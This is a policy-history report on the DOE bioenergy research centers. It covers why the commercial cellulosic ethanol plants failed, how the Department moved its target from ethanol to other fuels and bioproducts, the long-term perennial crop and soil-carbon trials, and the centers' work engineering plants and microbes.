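The U.S. Department of Energy's *Lignocellulosic Biomass for Advanced Biofuels and Bioproducts* (2015) listed six new American plants with a combined capacity of 90 million gallons a year, about 5 percent of the 2014 schedule. By December 8, 2014, the country had produced 594,316 gallons of cellulosic ethanol that year.

The three largest plants on that list closed or stopped commercial production within about five years. So did an earlier plant owned by KiOR, a Texas company that made gasoline and diesel from wood using heat and a catalyst.

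| Company and site | Product | Capacity, million gallons a year | Opened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KiOR, Columbus, Mississippi | Gasoline and diesel | About 13 | Late 2012 | Stopped production in early 2014; bankrupt that November |
| POET-DSM, Emmetsburg, Iowa | Ethanol | 20 | September 2014 | Paused commercial production in late 2019 |
| Abengoa, Hugoton, Kansas | Ethanol | 25 | October 2014 | Closed in late 2015; sold in 2016 |
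| DuPont, Nevada, Iowa | Ethanol | 30 | October 2015 | Put up for sale in late 2017; sold in 2018 |

The immediate causes differed. Abengoa's Spanish parent company was close to insolvency. DuPont had just merged with Dow, and the new management did not want the business. When POET-DSM stopped, it blamed EPA's handling of the mandate, but it had also struggled for years with pretreatment and with dirty bales of corn stover. None of the four plants sustained anything close to its design output. The German company Verbio bought DuPont's plant and converted it to make natural gas from corn stover.

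Falling oil prices made it harder for cellulosic ethanol to compete with gasoline. Crude fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016, or from about $2.40 a gallon to about 70 cents. The factory that Humbird and colleagues modeled in 2011 would have sold ethanol at $2.15 a gallon. Because ethanol has only 68 percent of the energy of gasoline, that is equivalent to paying $3.16 for a gallon of gasoline. That was an optimistic price for a mature industry, and no first factory could have matched it.

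These failures are weak evidence about the centers' science. The ethanol plants used "well-established technologies," according to the U.S. Department of Energy, and their designers had chosen them before most of the centers' results were available. The failures are better evidence about the choice of target, though KiOR's suggests that choosing ethanol was not the only mistake. KiOR made drop-in fuels, so the blend wall did not affect it. It failed because its yields were far below its projections.

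### How the Department changed the target

Two Department workshops led to the change. The first, in 2013, dealt with sustainability, specifically how energy crops interact with soil, water and microbes, and how to breed crops that need fewer scarce resources. It widened the program but did not change the choice of fuel.

The second workshop did revisit the target. On June 23 and 24, 2014, 45 experts from companies, universities and national laboratories met in Washington. They worked in four groups, covering crops, breaking down biomass, "specialty fuels" other than ethanol, and bioproducts. The last two subjects went beyond the 2006 plan for ethanol. In their report the following February, the participants gave the blend wall as the reason for looking beyond ethanol. Corn and cane ethanol had saturated the E10 market, E15 and E85 had been slow to grow, and without new incentives for ethanol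 the focus had to move to other fuels.

They also had a scientific argument for changing the target. Engineers had become much better at redesigning the chemistry inside microbes, so a laboratory could now make many molecules besides ethanol. Chemicals also sell for more per kilogram than fuel, so a factory that made both could use income from the chemicals to support fuel production.

The experts seem to have advised more on how to make the change than on whether to make it. The Department had already assigned half of the discussion groups to products beyond ethanol. In slides for its advisory committee that October, the U.S. Department of Energy (2014) said it expected an assessment of the science behind "advanced cellulosic biofuels and bioproducts," a phrase that doesn't mention ethanol.

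In June 2014 oil cost more than $100 a barrel and none of the three big ethanol plants had opened, so the case for moving on from ethanol rested on the blend wall and on what microbes could now make. By the time the Department published its call for proposals in March 2016, oil was below $50, KiOR was bankrupt and Abengoa's plant was shut. But the call repeated the 2014 reasoning and a list of scientific advances almost word for word. It limited eligible fuels to those "other than ethanol," and bioproducts to direct replacements for chemicals made from oil or gas.

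The Department of Energy has since broadened its definition of a bioproduct. Two years after the call, it was also counting novel chemicals. This made success harder to measure, because a novel chemical, unlike a replacement, has no existing market price to beat. By May 2026 the stated range had grown again. *Delivering Advanced Biofuels & Bioproducts to the Marketplace* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026) describes the centers' work as covering advanced biofuels such as isobutanol, along with chemicals and materials from "a variety of natural resources."

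In its fiscal 2027 request, the Department of Energy wants the centers to build artificial intelligence into their research plans to speed up the design of plants and microbes. This is part of the Genesis Mission, an administration program that aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. As one example of results so far, the department cites CatPred, a deep-learning system that researchers at the Center for Bioenergy Innovation built to predict how fast an enzyme will work, using its sequence and three-dimensional structure. Measuring these speeds one enzyme at a time is slow, and the lack of data has held back attempts to model whole cells. But AI is a means of reaching a target, and a center could adopt it thoroughly without getting any closer to a product that anyone would buy.

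### How techno-economic analysis steers research

Once ethanol was ruled out, the centers needed a way to choose among thousands of candidate molecules. In its 2016 call, the Department of Energy suggested techno-economic analysis, a five-step method for finding where research would have the most effect on cost.

1. The analyst draws the whole factory as a chain of operations, from the truckload of biomass to the finished product, and works out how much material and energy enters and leaves each one. Yields come from laboratory data or from assumed future improvements.
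2. From those flows, the analyst sizes the equipment and estimates what it would cost to build.
3. The analyst adds yearly running costs, such as biomass, enzymes, chemicals and wages, and subtracts income from anything else the factory sells.
4. Financial assumptions turn the construction cost into a yearly charge. The most important is the discount rate, which is the return that investors require.
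5. The analyst solves for the price at which income exactly covers costs, including that return, and then changes the inputs one at a time to see which of them moves the price most.

In its simplest form, the calculation in the last step is:

price per gallon = (yearly capital charge + yearly running costs − yearly income from other products) ÷ gallons sold per year

The discount rate has a surprisingly large effect on the capital charge per gallon. Take a factory that costs $400 million, lasts 30 years and makes 60 million gallons a year, which is close to the one Humbird and colleagues modeled. If investors wanted no return, the capital charge would be $13.3 million a year, or 22 cents a gallon. If they wanted 10 percent, the same factory's charge would be $42.4 million a year, or 71 cents a gallon.

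*Techno-economic analysis of an integrated biorefinery to convert poplar into jet fuel* estimates that a mid-sized factory earning a 15 percent return could sell jet fuel at $3.13 a gallon, far below the $7.00 that subsidized renewable jet fuel was selling for. A small factory earning a 20 percent return could not sell it for less than $7.00. Both results assume that the factory can sell xylitol, a sweetener, at $4,200 a tonne and formic acid at $1,000 a tonne, no matter how much of each it makes.

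The method is most useful to a research manager when it starts from a price and works back to a laboratory target. *Techno-economic assessment of microbial limonene production*, for example, started from an estimated market price of about $8 to $20 a kilogram for limonene, a citrus-scented oil used in cleaners and flavorings. To produce it for less than $20 a kilogram, microbes would have to make at least 0.7 kilograms per cubic meter of tank per hour, about 20 times the rate they could reach at the time. A center director can then decide whether a twentyfold improvement is a reasonable five-year goal and how much progress to expect by the third year.

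### A worked example: growing the chemical inside the crop

Researchers at the Joint BioEnergy Institute applied the method to a different idea, having the crop make the valuable chemical itself. A factory would extract the chemical, then turn the rest of the plant into fuel. In *Accumulation of high-value bioproducts in planta can improve the economics*, Yang, Baral and colleagues (2020) calculated how much of a chemical the plant would need to contain before extraction paid for itself, and how much more would bring the fuel down to a target of $2.50 a gallon.

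Suppose, in round numbers, that a tonne of dry sorghum yields 80 gallons of ethanol that would cost $3.00 a gallon without limonene sales, that limonene sells for $8 a kilogram, and that extracting it costs $48 per tonne of sorghum, including the extra equipment. If the plant is 0.6 percent limonene by dry weight, each tonne contains 6 kilograms, worth $48, so the factory breaks even on limonene and the ethanol still costs $3.00. Cutting that by 50 cents a gallon takes another $40 per tonne, or 5 more kilograms of limonene if extracting the extra adds no cost. The breeder's target is therefore 1.1 percent. Below 0.6 percent, the factory loses money on limonene and would do better with unmodified sorghum.

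The full model has many more parts, and it covered five compounds that companies already extract from plants. Yang and colleagues grouped them by market price:

| Compounds | Market price per kilogram | Content at which extraction starts to pay, share of dry weight |
|---|---|---|
| Artemisinin (a malaria drug) and cannabidiol | Over $100 and $10 to $100 | 0.01 to 0.02 percent |
| Limonene, latex and the plastic PHB | Under $10 | 0.3 to 1.2 percent |

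Their limonene threshold, used above, was about 0.6 percent. One of the researchers said in UC Davis' *Making Biofuels Cheaper by Putting Plants to Work with Patrick Shih* that the amounts needed are "well within reach."

But five commercial-scale factories could supply all the limonene the world was expected to buy in 2025. Meeting the old 16-billion-gallon mandate would have taken more than 250 factories of the size that Humbird and colleagues modeled. Limonene could therefore help the first few factories, but its price would collapse as more opened, and it would be worth very little to the rest. The researchers recommended engineering crops to make many different products, which would spread production across more markets but multiply the work for plant scientists.

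Later results suggest that plants can reach the thresholds. In *Engineered Accumulation of Protocatechuate in Corn Biomass to Enhance Biomanufacturing*, researchers raised protocatechuate, a building block for other chemicals, to 2.9 percent of the dry weight of corn. An earlier model of sorghum had put the break-even point for lowering the cost of fuel at 0.3 percent. But plants also have to compete with microbes that make the same chemicals in tanks. Yang, Liu and colleagues compared the two for four compounds. For one closely related to protocatechuate, plants needed about 3 percent to match the theoretical best for microbes, roughly ten times the break-even point for fuel.

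These models often rely on assumptions that go beyond what experiments have shown. *Engineered plants provide a photosynthetic platform* estimated that sorghum could make a sugar found in human milk more cheaply than bacteria could. It assumed that the sugar would make up 0.31 percent of the sorghum, the highest level the researchers had achieved after purification, in a different plant. The estimate is a good reason to try sorghum, but it is weak evidence of how well sorghum will perform.

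Yang, Baral and colleagues used cellulosic ethanol as the fuel in their model, four years after the Department had ruled it out as a target. This was sensible, since ethanol is the best-studied case and the lesson about co-products applies to any fuel. Their choice also shows that the centers could have kept publishing a modeled price for ethanol beside the price of each new fuel with little extra work, and the Department could have required them to do so.

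### Telling a change of target from drift

Four checks help to tell a justified change from drift, and the ethanol decision does well on some of them and badly on others.

A change of target should follow from something the program or its funder has learned. The Department had learned that gasoline demand had stopped growing, that E85 had not caught on, and that engineered microbes could make far more products than in 2006. The blend wall was a much weaker reason, because the Department could have calculated it when the program began. Electric cars later added another reason, which the 2014 workshop did not rely on. *Plant Biosystems Design Research Roadmap 1.0* (2020) explains that they have shifted the main opportunity for biofuels toward aviation, where batteries are too heavy. Jets also need a denser fuel than ethanol.

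Who chooses the new goal also matters, because a team that chooses its own will tend to pick one it can meet. Here the Department chose, with outside advice. The workshop's two chairs and eight discussion group leaders came from ten institutions, none of which led a center. The Department then held an open competition for the new goal, which gave newcomers with better ideas a chance to win, and the University of Illinois entered the program this way. A funder who wants to change direction would do well to follow this example and wait for the next competition, since a renewal offers the new goal only to people hired for the old one.

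A real change of target also ends some existing work. Ethanol was no longer an eligible fuel, but much of the work went on as before. Oak Ridge kept its ethanol-making bacterium, now aiming to make other products with it. That may well have been right, since a microbe that digests cellulose is useful whatever it makes afterward. But if nearly all the work continues under the new goal, then either the old goal never determined what work was done, or the new one doesn't either.

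The Department did worst at assessing its progress toward the old goal before replacing it. Its 2015 report did this only in part. The participants admitted that the first plants fell well short of policymakers' expectations, and they compared progress on one-step processing with what the 2006 plan had anticipated. But the executive summary doesn't give the cost of making cellulosic ethanol at the time, and it describes the program's goals as having "matured" from ethanol to other products, which suggests that the ethanol goal had been met.

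The 2015 report could have supplied most of a proper scorecard. The due dates below are counted from the 2006 plan, except the first, which President Bush set.

| Original goal | Due | Position when the target changed |
|---|---|---|
| Cellulosic ethanol competitive with gasoline | 2012 | Missed |
| Better pretreatment, enzymes and fermentation | 2011 | Real progress, but recalcitrance was still the biggest obstacle to cheap processing |
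| Microbes that ferment all the sugars | 2016 | Yeasts that ferment five-carbon sugars were common in laboratories and pilot plants |
| New energy crops for industry | 2016 | No dedicated energy crop had reached industrial scale |

This is a respectable record for nine years of basic research, but the main barrier named in 2006 remained when the program moved on to products that face the same barrier.

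The push toward AI does worse on these checks so far. AI has become very good at predicting how proteins behave, so something has been learned. But the administration made the decision for the whole research office at once, in a budget request. In that request, it did not identify which line of the centers' work AI will replace, or assess progress toward the 2016 goal of cheaper fuels and chemicals. Applicants in the coming re-competition could fill these gaps by stating which step in their process AI should make cheaper, and by how much.

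### Did the new goal hide a failure?

Critics can make a fairly strong case that the program redefined success after missing its goal. It promised competitive cellulosic ethanol by 2012, did not deliver it, and received a new goal with no deadline. Each new goal has been broader than the last, expanding from one fuel to many, then to chemicals, then to materials. A program that can broaden its goal every ten years can't fail. EPA's treatment of landfill gas shows how easily a broader category can hide a shortfall. Once EPA counted the gas as cellulosic biofuel, production looked healthy, but the fuel Congress had in mind was still missing.

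Critics can also argue that the new goal was no easier. The workshop participants warned that fuels other than ethanol would face many of the same difficulties, including the cost of sugar and the compounds that poison microbes. A fuel that replaces gasoline directly avoids the blend wall but still competes with oil, so the collapse in oil prices hurt it just as much. Companies had already tried moving from fuel to chemicals. Amyris and Solazyme both set out to make fuel with engineered microbes, then turned to higher-priced ingredients for products such as cosmetics and food. Solazyme, by then renamed TerraVia, went bankrupt in 2017, and Amyris in 2023.

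The Department's defenders reply that the knowledge carried over. Isobutanol and jet fuel can be made from plant-wall sugar just as ethanol can, so better pretreatment, better enzymes and more digestible crops keep their value when the final product changes. The 2006 call and the Joint BioEnergy Institute's plans had also left room for other fuels from the start. On this view, the program's real target was the plant cell wall, and the fuel gave the work a concrete goal.

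The reply is largely right about the science, but less so for some of the newer work. CABBI's oil-bearing grasses, for instance, are designed to avoid the need to break down the cell wall, so they benefit less from a decade of research on how to do it.

It doesn't answer the complaint about accounting, though. If the knowledge carried over, that is a reason to keep paying the teams, and the Department could have said so while also reporting that the first goal had been missed and why. This would have been easy to admit in 2016, when low oil prices and a saturated ethanol market gave everyone an honest excuse. Because the Department didn't, the next group of planners inherited no agreed account of whether the science, the market or the schedule had been wrong. The program needed different research in the first case, a different product in the second and more time in the third.

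## Research that needed more than one award: crops, field plots, microbes and shared tools

The Department's best defense for dropping ethanol was that knowledge about plants and microbes would remain useful. Much of that knowledge took ten years or more to produce, so researchers began the work under one award and finished it under another, sometimes for a different product.

### Perennial crops at two sites

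The Great Lakes Bioenergy Research Center (GLBRC) planted its longest-running experiment in May and June 2008, within a year of winning its first award. *Comparative productivity of alternative cellulosic bioenergy cropping systems* (Sanford, Oates and colleagues, 2016) describes seven candidate crops that the team grew side by side at two sites. Arlington, Wisconsin, has deep prairie soil, while Michigan State University's Kellogg Biological Station has sandier soil that held about half as much carbon.

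The researchers marked out five blocks at each site and randomly assigned each crop one plot in every block, so that a patch of good soil could not favor one crop. Each plot was 27 by 43 meters, large enough for ordinary farm machinery. The crops were corn, switchgrass, giant miscanthus (a tall Asian grass), hybrid poplar, a mixture of five native grasses, a restored prairie of 18 species, and whatever came up by itself after the last plowing, which ecologists call early successional vegetation.

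Several of the plantings failed or were badly damaged. More than 95 percent of the Wisconsin miscanthus died in its first winter, so the team replanted it in 2010 and first harvested it in 2011. In Michigan, storms flooded the newly sown grasses and prairie, and the team had to sow them again in 2009. A leaf fungus stripped the Wisconsin poplars bare by mid-September 2010, and in the worst block only 22 percent of the trees were still alive at harvest three years later. In the first two seasons, only the corn and the volunteer plants gave a harvest each year at both sites.

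The table gives average harvests from 2010 to 2013, in tonnes of dry matter per hectare per year. A hectare is about 2.5 acres.

| Crop | Wisconsin | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Corn, grain and stover together | 16.6 | 12.3 |
| Miscanthus | 11.9 | 15.6 |
| Switchgrass | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| Native grass mixture | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Restored prairie | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Early successional vegetation | 2.8 | 2.6 |

Poplar is missing because the researchers cut it only once, after six years. In Michigan it yielded 55 tonnes a hectare over the whole period, compared with about 65 for corn or miscanthus.

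Corn yielded the most on the richer soil, but most of its weight is grain, which people and animals eat. Its harvestable stover came to about 6.0 tonnes in Wisconsin and 3.7 in Michigan, and switchgrass matched or beat that with a third of the nitrogen fertilizer. Over six years, mixtures of species did not outyield single crops, although the team had expected them to, as they have in some other experiments. The machines collected only about 54 percent of what the grasses had grown by late summer, so better timing and equipment could raise yields without new genetics. The work took eight years from planting to publication.

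#### The carbon underground

Much of the expected climate benefit of perennial grasses comes from their roots, which can add carbon to the soil. Gelfand, Hamilton and colleagues (2020) used nine seasons of data from the same plots to calculate a full greenhouse gas balance in *Empirical Evidence for the Potential Climate Benefits of Decarbonizing Light Vehicle Transport*. They measured yields and the nitrous oxide and methane that passed between soil and air, then added the emissions from fertilizer, herbicide and diesel. Ethanol from corn stover came to about 20 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule, compared with 94 for gasoline. Ethanol from switchgrass came to −5 grams in Michigan and −44 in Wisconsin, meaning that growing the crop and making the fuel would remove more greenhouse gas than they released.

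They did not measure the gain in soil carbon that makes those numbers negative. Nobody can reliably detect a change in total soil carbon at these sites in less than about ten years, so they estimated it from nearby land that had been under permanent vegetation for a long time:

yearly gain = (carbon in old, undisturbed soil − carbon in the plot in 2008) ÷ 50 years

In Michigan, the top 20 centimeters of soil in the plots held about 36 tonnes of carbon per hectare in 2008, while never-plowed grassland nearby held about 52. Recovering the difference over 50 years would add 0.31 tonnes of carbon per hectare a year, equivalent to 1.15 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The researchers considered 50 years a cautious choice, since a faster recovery would mean a larger yearly gain.

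The formula gives every perennial grassland at a site the same credit per hectare for the soil's gain, whatever grows there. Prairie yields little fuel, so its credit is divided among fewer megajoules, which helps to explain why restored prairie had the best score of all, −179 grams in Wisconsin.

Three years later, *Long-term changes in soil carbon and nitrogen fractions* (Perry, Falvo and colleagues, 2023) reported a longer record, from Michigan soil sampled directly four times over 12 years. The formula implies a gain of almost 4 tonnes of carbon per hectare over that time. Carbon rose under the native grass mixture, reaching 34.8 tonnes per hectare in the top 25 centimeters, against 28.4 under unplowed corn. Under switchgrass, it only held steady, at 30.8 tonnes.

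The estimate was therefore reasonable for the mixture but too generous for switchgrass alone, which a farmer is more likely to plant. Assuming a yield of 6 tonnes a hectare and 80 gallons of ethanol a tonne, removing the soil carbon credit raises the Michigan figure from −5 to roughly 25 grams. That is still about three-quarters below gasoline, but switchgrass no longer looks better than corn stover.

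The land's history may explain some of the difference. *Agricultural management legacy effects on switchgrass growth and soil carbon gains* reports on switchgrass grown in a field with a 30-year record of different plowing and fertilizer treatments. Topsoil carbon rose between 2007 and 2023 wherever the land had been fertilized, and rose most where it had also gone unplowed.

#### Yields that peak and fall

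The most important result came in 2025, seventeen years after planting and during the center's fourth award. *Switchgrass (Panicum Virgatum) and miscanthus (Miscanthus × Giganteus) long-term yield patterns* (Tejera-Nieves, Córdova and colleagues, 2025) pooled more than 200 plantings in Michigan and Wisconsin, each with 5 to 15 years of harvests. Yields rose for four or five years and then fell, by 30 to 47 percent of the peak for switchgrass and 14 to 40 percent for miscanthus. Weather explained little of this pattern. Nitrogen fertilizer raised the peak by 10 to 20 percent and slowed the decline but did not stop it, so something else must run short as the plants age.

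The yields in the table above therefore come from crops near their peak. If 6 tonnes was the Michigan switchgrass's peak, a farmer could expect between 3.2 and 4.2 tonnes once the decline had ended. Tejera-Nieves and colleagues calculated that a farmer would earn most over 30 years by replanting switchgrass five years after its peak and miscanthus nine years after. But frequent replanting reduces the environmental benefits, according to the Great Lakes Bioenergy Research Center's summary *Replanting bioenergy crops at the right time boosts profits*. The summary suggests that sowing extra seed into aging stands or lightly tilling them could revive the crop more gently.

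Illinois researchers independently reached a similar result. Kantola and colleagues studied plots on the university's Energy Farm from 2008 to 2018 and found that perennial grasses yielded less than scientists had first predicted (CABBI, 2023). Miscanthus recovered once the team began fertilizing it after the drought of 2012 and 2013. CABBI inherited the plots, which were nine years old when it opened.

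#### How the experiment has changed

*GLBRC Biofuel Cropping System Experiment*, from the Kellogg station's long-term ecological research program (KBS LTER), describes how GLBRC has changed the design. The original experiment also included a rotation of corn, soybeans and canola, which the team replaced in 2012 with corn and soybeans with cover crops. It dropped those in 2018 and moved toward sorghum. It retired the whole Wisconsin site at the end of the 2017 season, when the center's second term was ending. Since then the long record has come from a single, rather poor soil. Someone would have to return to Wisconsin and sample the prairie soil to check whether it gained carbon as quickly as the 2020 estimate assumed.

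The team has also measured less often over time. It sampled soil nitrogen roughly every two weeks from 2010 to 2012, three times a year in 2014 and 2015, and once a year since 2016. But when it changed instruments, it usually ran the old and new ones together for a while, so that a jump caused by the switch would not be mistaken for a change in the field. It also archives part of every deep soil core, so later researchers can test soil from 2008 for things nobody thought to measure then.

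The switchgrass, miscanthus, native grasses and prairie planted in 2008 are still growing in Michigan. The Great Lakes Bioenergy Research Center's *Field Experiments* lists newer plantings, including nine switchgrass varieties sown in 2021 and switchgrass mixed with prairie flowers, begun in 2024. If the 2024 plots behave like the older ones, they will reach their peak yield in 2028 or 2029 and show a reliable change in soil carbon around 2034, both after the center's current funding ends in September 2027.

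### Marginal land and the older plots

The center published its best-known early result in 2013, when its plots were only five years old. According to the LTER Network, Gelfand and colleagues estimated in *Nature* that plants grown on the Midwest's marginal land, which is poorly suited to food crops, could supply up to 5.5 billion gallons of ethanol a year. That is about a third of the 16 billion gallons of cellulosic fuel Congress had wanted for 2022.

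The DOE Office of Science's *Using Marginal Lands for Biofuels* credits the 2013 study to GLBRC and says it drew on 20 years of data. Those data came from an older experiment at the Kellogg station that began in 1988, according to *Farming for Ecosystem Services*. The National Science Foundation supports that experiment through its Long Term Ecological Research program. The foundation also helped pay for the 2013 study, along with NASA, Michigan State and two Department of Energy offices.

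The center contributed the energy question, much of the greenhouse gas accounting and a large computer model. The researchers used yields of fertilized wild vegetation from the old plots to simulate yields across ten states in squares 60 meters wide. They then looked for places where land within 80 kilometers could supply a biofuel factory making at least 24 million gallons a year. They finished within the center's first six years because another agency had already been running the field experiment for two decades.

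The center's own plots would have supported a much lower estimate at that point. Wild vegetation yielded up to 7.9 tonnes a hectare on the old plots with fertilizer, but less than 3 on the new ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the new plots received less than half as much nitrogen. They were also young, and Sanford and colleagues note that the old vegetation took until its eighth season to stay above 5 tonnes.

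The Great Lakes Bioenergy Research Center's later work also uses both old and new plots. Its *Long-term study quantifies management impacts on soil carbon stores* reports 25 years of change in ten ecosystems, including farmland, planted trees and forest. The researchers had soil cores from 2001, 2013 and 2022, and the earliest set predates the center.

In 2013 the center began testing marginal land directly on abandoned, low-fertility fields at three sites in Michigan and two in Wisconsin. It planted switchgrass, miscanthus, poplar, native grasses and prairie, left some plots to wild vegetation, and grew everything with and without fertilizer. After seven years of harvests, switchgrass was the most consistent crop across the sites, and fertilizer raised every crop's yield. The wild vegetation that the 2013 estimate relied on did not improve with time. The Great Lakes Bioenergy Research Center's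 *No single bioenergy crop best suited for marginal lands* gives the general result in its title. Good yields on poor land are possible, but planners have to choose crops site by site, which makes a forecast for ten states much harder.

The marginal sites also produced a result that crop scientists working alone would probably have missed. From 2018 to 2021, researchers put shelters over some of the switchgrass to keep the rain off. Chipkar and colleagues found in a 2024 paper (listed in KBS LTER's *Publications for the Biofuel Cropping System Experiment*) that heat and dry soil together cut the yield and also left plant material that hindered fermentation. A drought could therefore reduce a biorefinery's output by more than the lost yield alone.

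### Plants with weaker cell walls

While GLBRC's ecologists studied grasses, its chemists tried to change how wood holds together. Wood contains lignin, a chain of small units called monolignols. Mild alkali breaks ester bonds but leaves most of the bonds between monolignols intact. John Ralph at Wisconsin and his collaborators wanted trees to build some ester bonds into their lignin, which they called zip-lignin because the chain would come apart in a mild alkaline bath, a little like a zipper.

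The idea is older than the center. In 2008, Grabber, Ralph and colleagues published a laboratory test in which they added monolignols carrying an ester bond to corn cell walls while lignin was forming. Alkali then removed the lignin more easily. To get a living plant to make these monolignols, they needed a gene for an enzyme that produces them. They found one in the Chinese medicinal plant *Angelica sinensis*, whose roots are rich in one of these compounds.

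Wilkerson and colleagues reported the finished tree in *Science* in April 2014, about seven years after the center's founding. They had put the gene into hybrid poplar and switched it on in the tissue that forms wood. Chemical analysis showed that the tree made the new units, moved them into the cell wall and built them into its lignin. Enzymes also released more sugar from the wood after a mild alkaline pretreatment. In 2016, Karlen and colleagues found that many ordinary plants already make small amounts of the same bond, so breeders may be able to increase it without a foreign gene.

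Zip-lignin still needs long-term testing outdoors. The 2014 paper established the chemistry in greenhouse trees, but poplars have to survive years of wind, insects and disease before harvest. The Wisconsin poplars that died of leaf spot were an ordinary commercial variety.

Oak Ridge's BioEnergy Science Center (BESC) took more of its altered plants to the field. One early success was switchgrass with reduced activity of COMT, an enzyme the plant uses to make lignin. In 2011, Fu and colleagues reported that greenhouse plants produced up to 38 percent more ethanol than unmodified ones. Baxter and colleagues then grew the plants outdoors for two seasons and reported in 2014 that they still produced up to 28 percent more ethanol, with no loss of yield and no extra rust disease.

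GAUT4 was a less obvious target. The gene encodes an enzyme that builds pectin, a gel-like polymer that makes up only a small part of a grass cell wall, and most researchers had concentrated on lignin. Debra Mohnen's group at the University of Georgia had been studying this family of enzymes before BESC began. The group and its BESC colleagues reduced the gene's activity in switchgrass and poplar, compared the plants with unmodified ones, and then ran a three-year field trial of the switchgrass.

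Biswal and colleagues published the results in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2018, after BESC's ten years had ended. The field-grown switchgrass yielded up to seven times as much sugar and ethanol and up to six times as much biomass as the controls. The researchers traced the effect to weaker cross-links between pectin molecules, which loosen the wall and make its sugar easier to extract.

A sixfold gain in yield is large enough to call for caution. "Up to" refers to the best line in the best comparison, and results from a trial plot of engineered plants may not hold in a field sown from seed. GLBRC's data also put the peak of a switchgrass stand in its fourth or fifth year, so the three-year trial ended too early to show whether the altered grass declines faster after its peak. The easier release of sugar is the more reliable finding, because it depends on the chemistry of the cell wall and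 fits what the team learned about pectin.

BESC also looked for wild trees whose cell walls were easy to break down. Studer and colleagues (2011) analyzed wood cores from 1,100 wild black cottonwoods, a species of poplar, and chose 47 with unusual lignin for closer tests. After a hot-water treatment, enzymes released as much as 92 percent of the available sugar from some of them. Breeders can use such trees directly as parents, but they have to wait for the offspring to grow.

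Both lines continue at Oak Ridge's current center, the Center for Bioenergy Innovation (CBI). At its June 2026 meeting it had separate teams for domesticating poplar and switchgrass, according to the center's *CBI showcases science, elevates early career researchers at annual meeting*. One prizewinning poster covered how gene-edited trees perform in different environments, so field testing was still under way 19 years after Oak Ridge won its first award.

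### Microbes that digest and ferment in one step

Consolidated bioprocessing is hard because microbes that digest cellulose tend to make little fuel, while good fuel makers such as yeast cannot digest cellulose. The centers tried both adding cellulose digestion to fuel makers and adding fuel production to cellulose digesters.

In 2011, Bokinsky and colleagues at the Joint BioEnergy Institute (JBEI) engineered *Escherichia coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, to make its own enzymes for breaking down cellulose and hemicellulose. The strains grew on switchgrass pretreated with ionic liquids and made substitutes or precursors for gasoline, diesel and jet fuel without any added enzymes. JBEI had planned to make fuel in a single tank in years ten to fifteen, and this demonstration came in year four. The process was very inefficient, and the researchers presented it as a proof of concept.

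BESC engineered two heat-loving, plant-digesting bacteria to make fuel. One of them, *Caldicellulosiruptor bescii*, can break down untreated plant material but does not naturally make ethanol. Chung and colleagues deleted a gene that diverts its sugar into lactic acid and added an ethanol-making gene from another bacterium. In 2014 they reported that ethanol made up 70 percent of the strain's fermentation products when it grew on untreated switchgrass. The ethanol concentration was 12.8 millimoles per liter, or about 0.6 grams per liter. Distillers generally want at least 40 grams per liter, because boiling ethanol off a weaker broth uses too much energy.

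The other bacterium, *Clostridium thermocellum*, digests cellulose faster than almost anything else known. Researchers could not reliably delete a chosen gene in it until about 2010, so BESC had to spend its first few years developing the tools to engineer it. The team then removed the pathways that led to other products and let the bacteria evolve in the laboratory in two stages, keeping the cells that made the most ethanol. In 2016, nine years after BESC started, Tian and colleagues reported 22.4 grams of ethanol per liter from 60 grams of pure cellulose. This was the best result for the species at the time, but a little over half of what a distiller would want.

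The table compares these results with others from the centers.

| Microbe | Product | Raw material | Grams per liter | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* and yeast (JBEI) | Bisabolene, for diesel | Laboratory sugars | Over 0.9 | 2011 |
| *C. bescii* (BESC) | Ethanol | Untreated switchgrass | 0.6 | 2014 |
| *C. thermocellum* (BESC) | Isobutanol | Pure cellulose | 5.4 | 2015 |
| *C. thermocellum* (BESC) | Ethanol | Pure cellulose | 22.4 | 2016 |
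| *Issatchenkia orientalis*, a yeast (CABBI) | Succinic acid | Sugarcane juice | 104.6 | 2023 |

Concentrations depend partly on the product, since cells tolerate some chemicals far better than others. But the two ethanol results differ almost 40-fold, and much of that gap probably comes from the raw material. The *C. bescii* team fed its bacteria whole grass, lignin included, at 20 grams per liter, while the *C. thermocellum* team used three times as much pure cellulose. The program set out in 2007 to use whole plants cheaply, and the best published figures for whole plants are still low.

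CBI has continued with *C. thermocellum* rather than *C. bescii*, and one-step processing still had its own team at the June 2026 meeting. A Wisconsin student's prizewinning poster there examined what *C. thermocellum* does after it stops growing and how one enzyme regulates its use of sugar. After almost two decades, researchers are still working out basic facts about the organism's metabolism.

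#### Other fuels and chemicals

JBEI's engineers concentrated on molecules that resemble oil products. In 2011, Peralta-Yahya and colleagues identified bisabolane, a compound similar to diesel, and engineered *E. coli* and yeast to make its precursor, bisabolene. A separate chemical step adds hydrogen to turn bisabolene into bisabolane.

Eleven years later, Cruz-Morales and colleagues reported a family of molecules with several triangular rings of carbon. The strained bonds in these rings store extra energy, and the researchers calculated that some of the fuels would hold more than 50 megajoules per liter, compared with about 35 for ordinary jet fuel. They searched thousands of bacterial genomes for enzymes that might make these molecules, moved the best candidates into a soil bacterium and raised its output 22-fold. Because the output started very low, this fuel is still at the stage bisabolane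 had reached in 2011 or a little before.

CABBI's work on succinic acid, a building block for plastics, has come closest to factory production. Most microbes that make the acid need a neutral tank, so the operator keeps adding alkali, which turns the acid into a salt. Converting the salt back requires a strong acid and creates waste. The yeast *Issatchenkia orientalis* tolerates acid and can work at pH 3, where about 94 percent of the product is already in its acid form and can crystallize straight out of the broth.

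Huimin Zhao's group at Illinois began working on this yeast before CABBI existed and in 2014 reported a strain that made 11.6 grams of succinic acid per liter. After CABBI opened in 2017, the group built a tool for deleting genes in the species, which few laboratories had engineered. In 2023, Tran and colleagues reported the resulting strain in *Nature Communications*. It made 109.5 grams per liter in a simple sugar medium and 104.6 in sugarcane juice. In a pilot tank 300 times larger, it made 63.1 grams per liter, and the team recovered 64 percent of the acid as crystals. In their model of a full factory, the process was financially viable and emitted 34 to 90 percent less greenhouse gas than making the acid from fossil sources.

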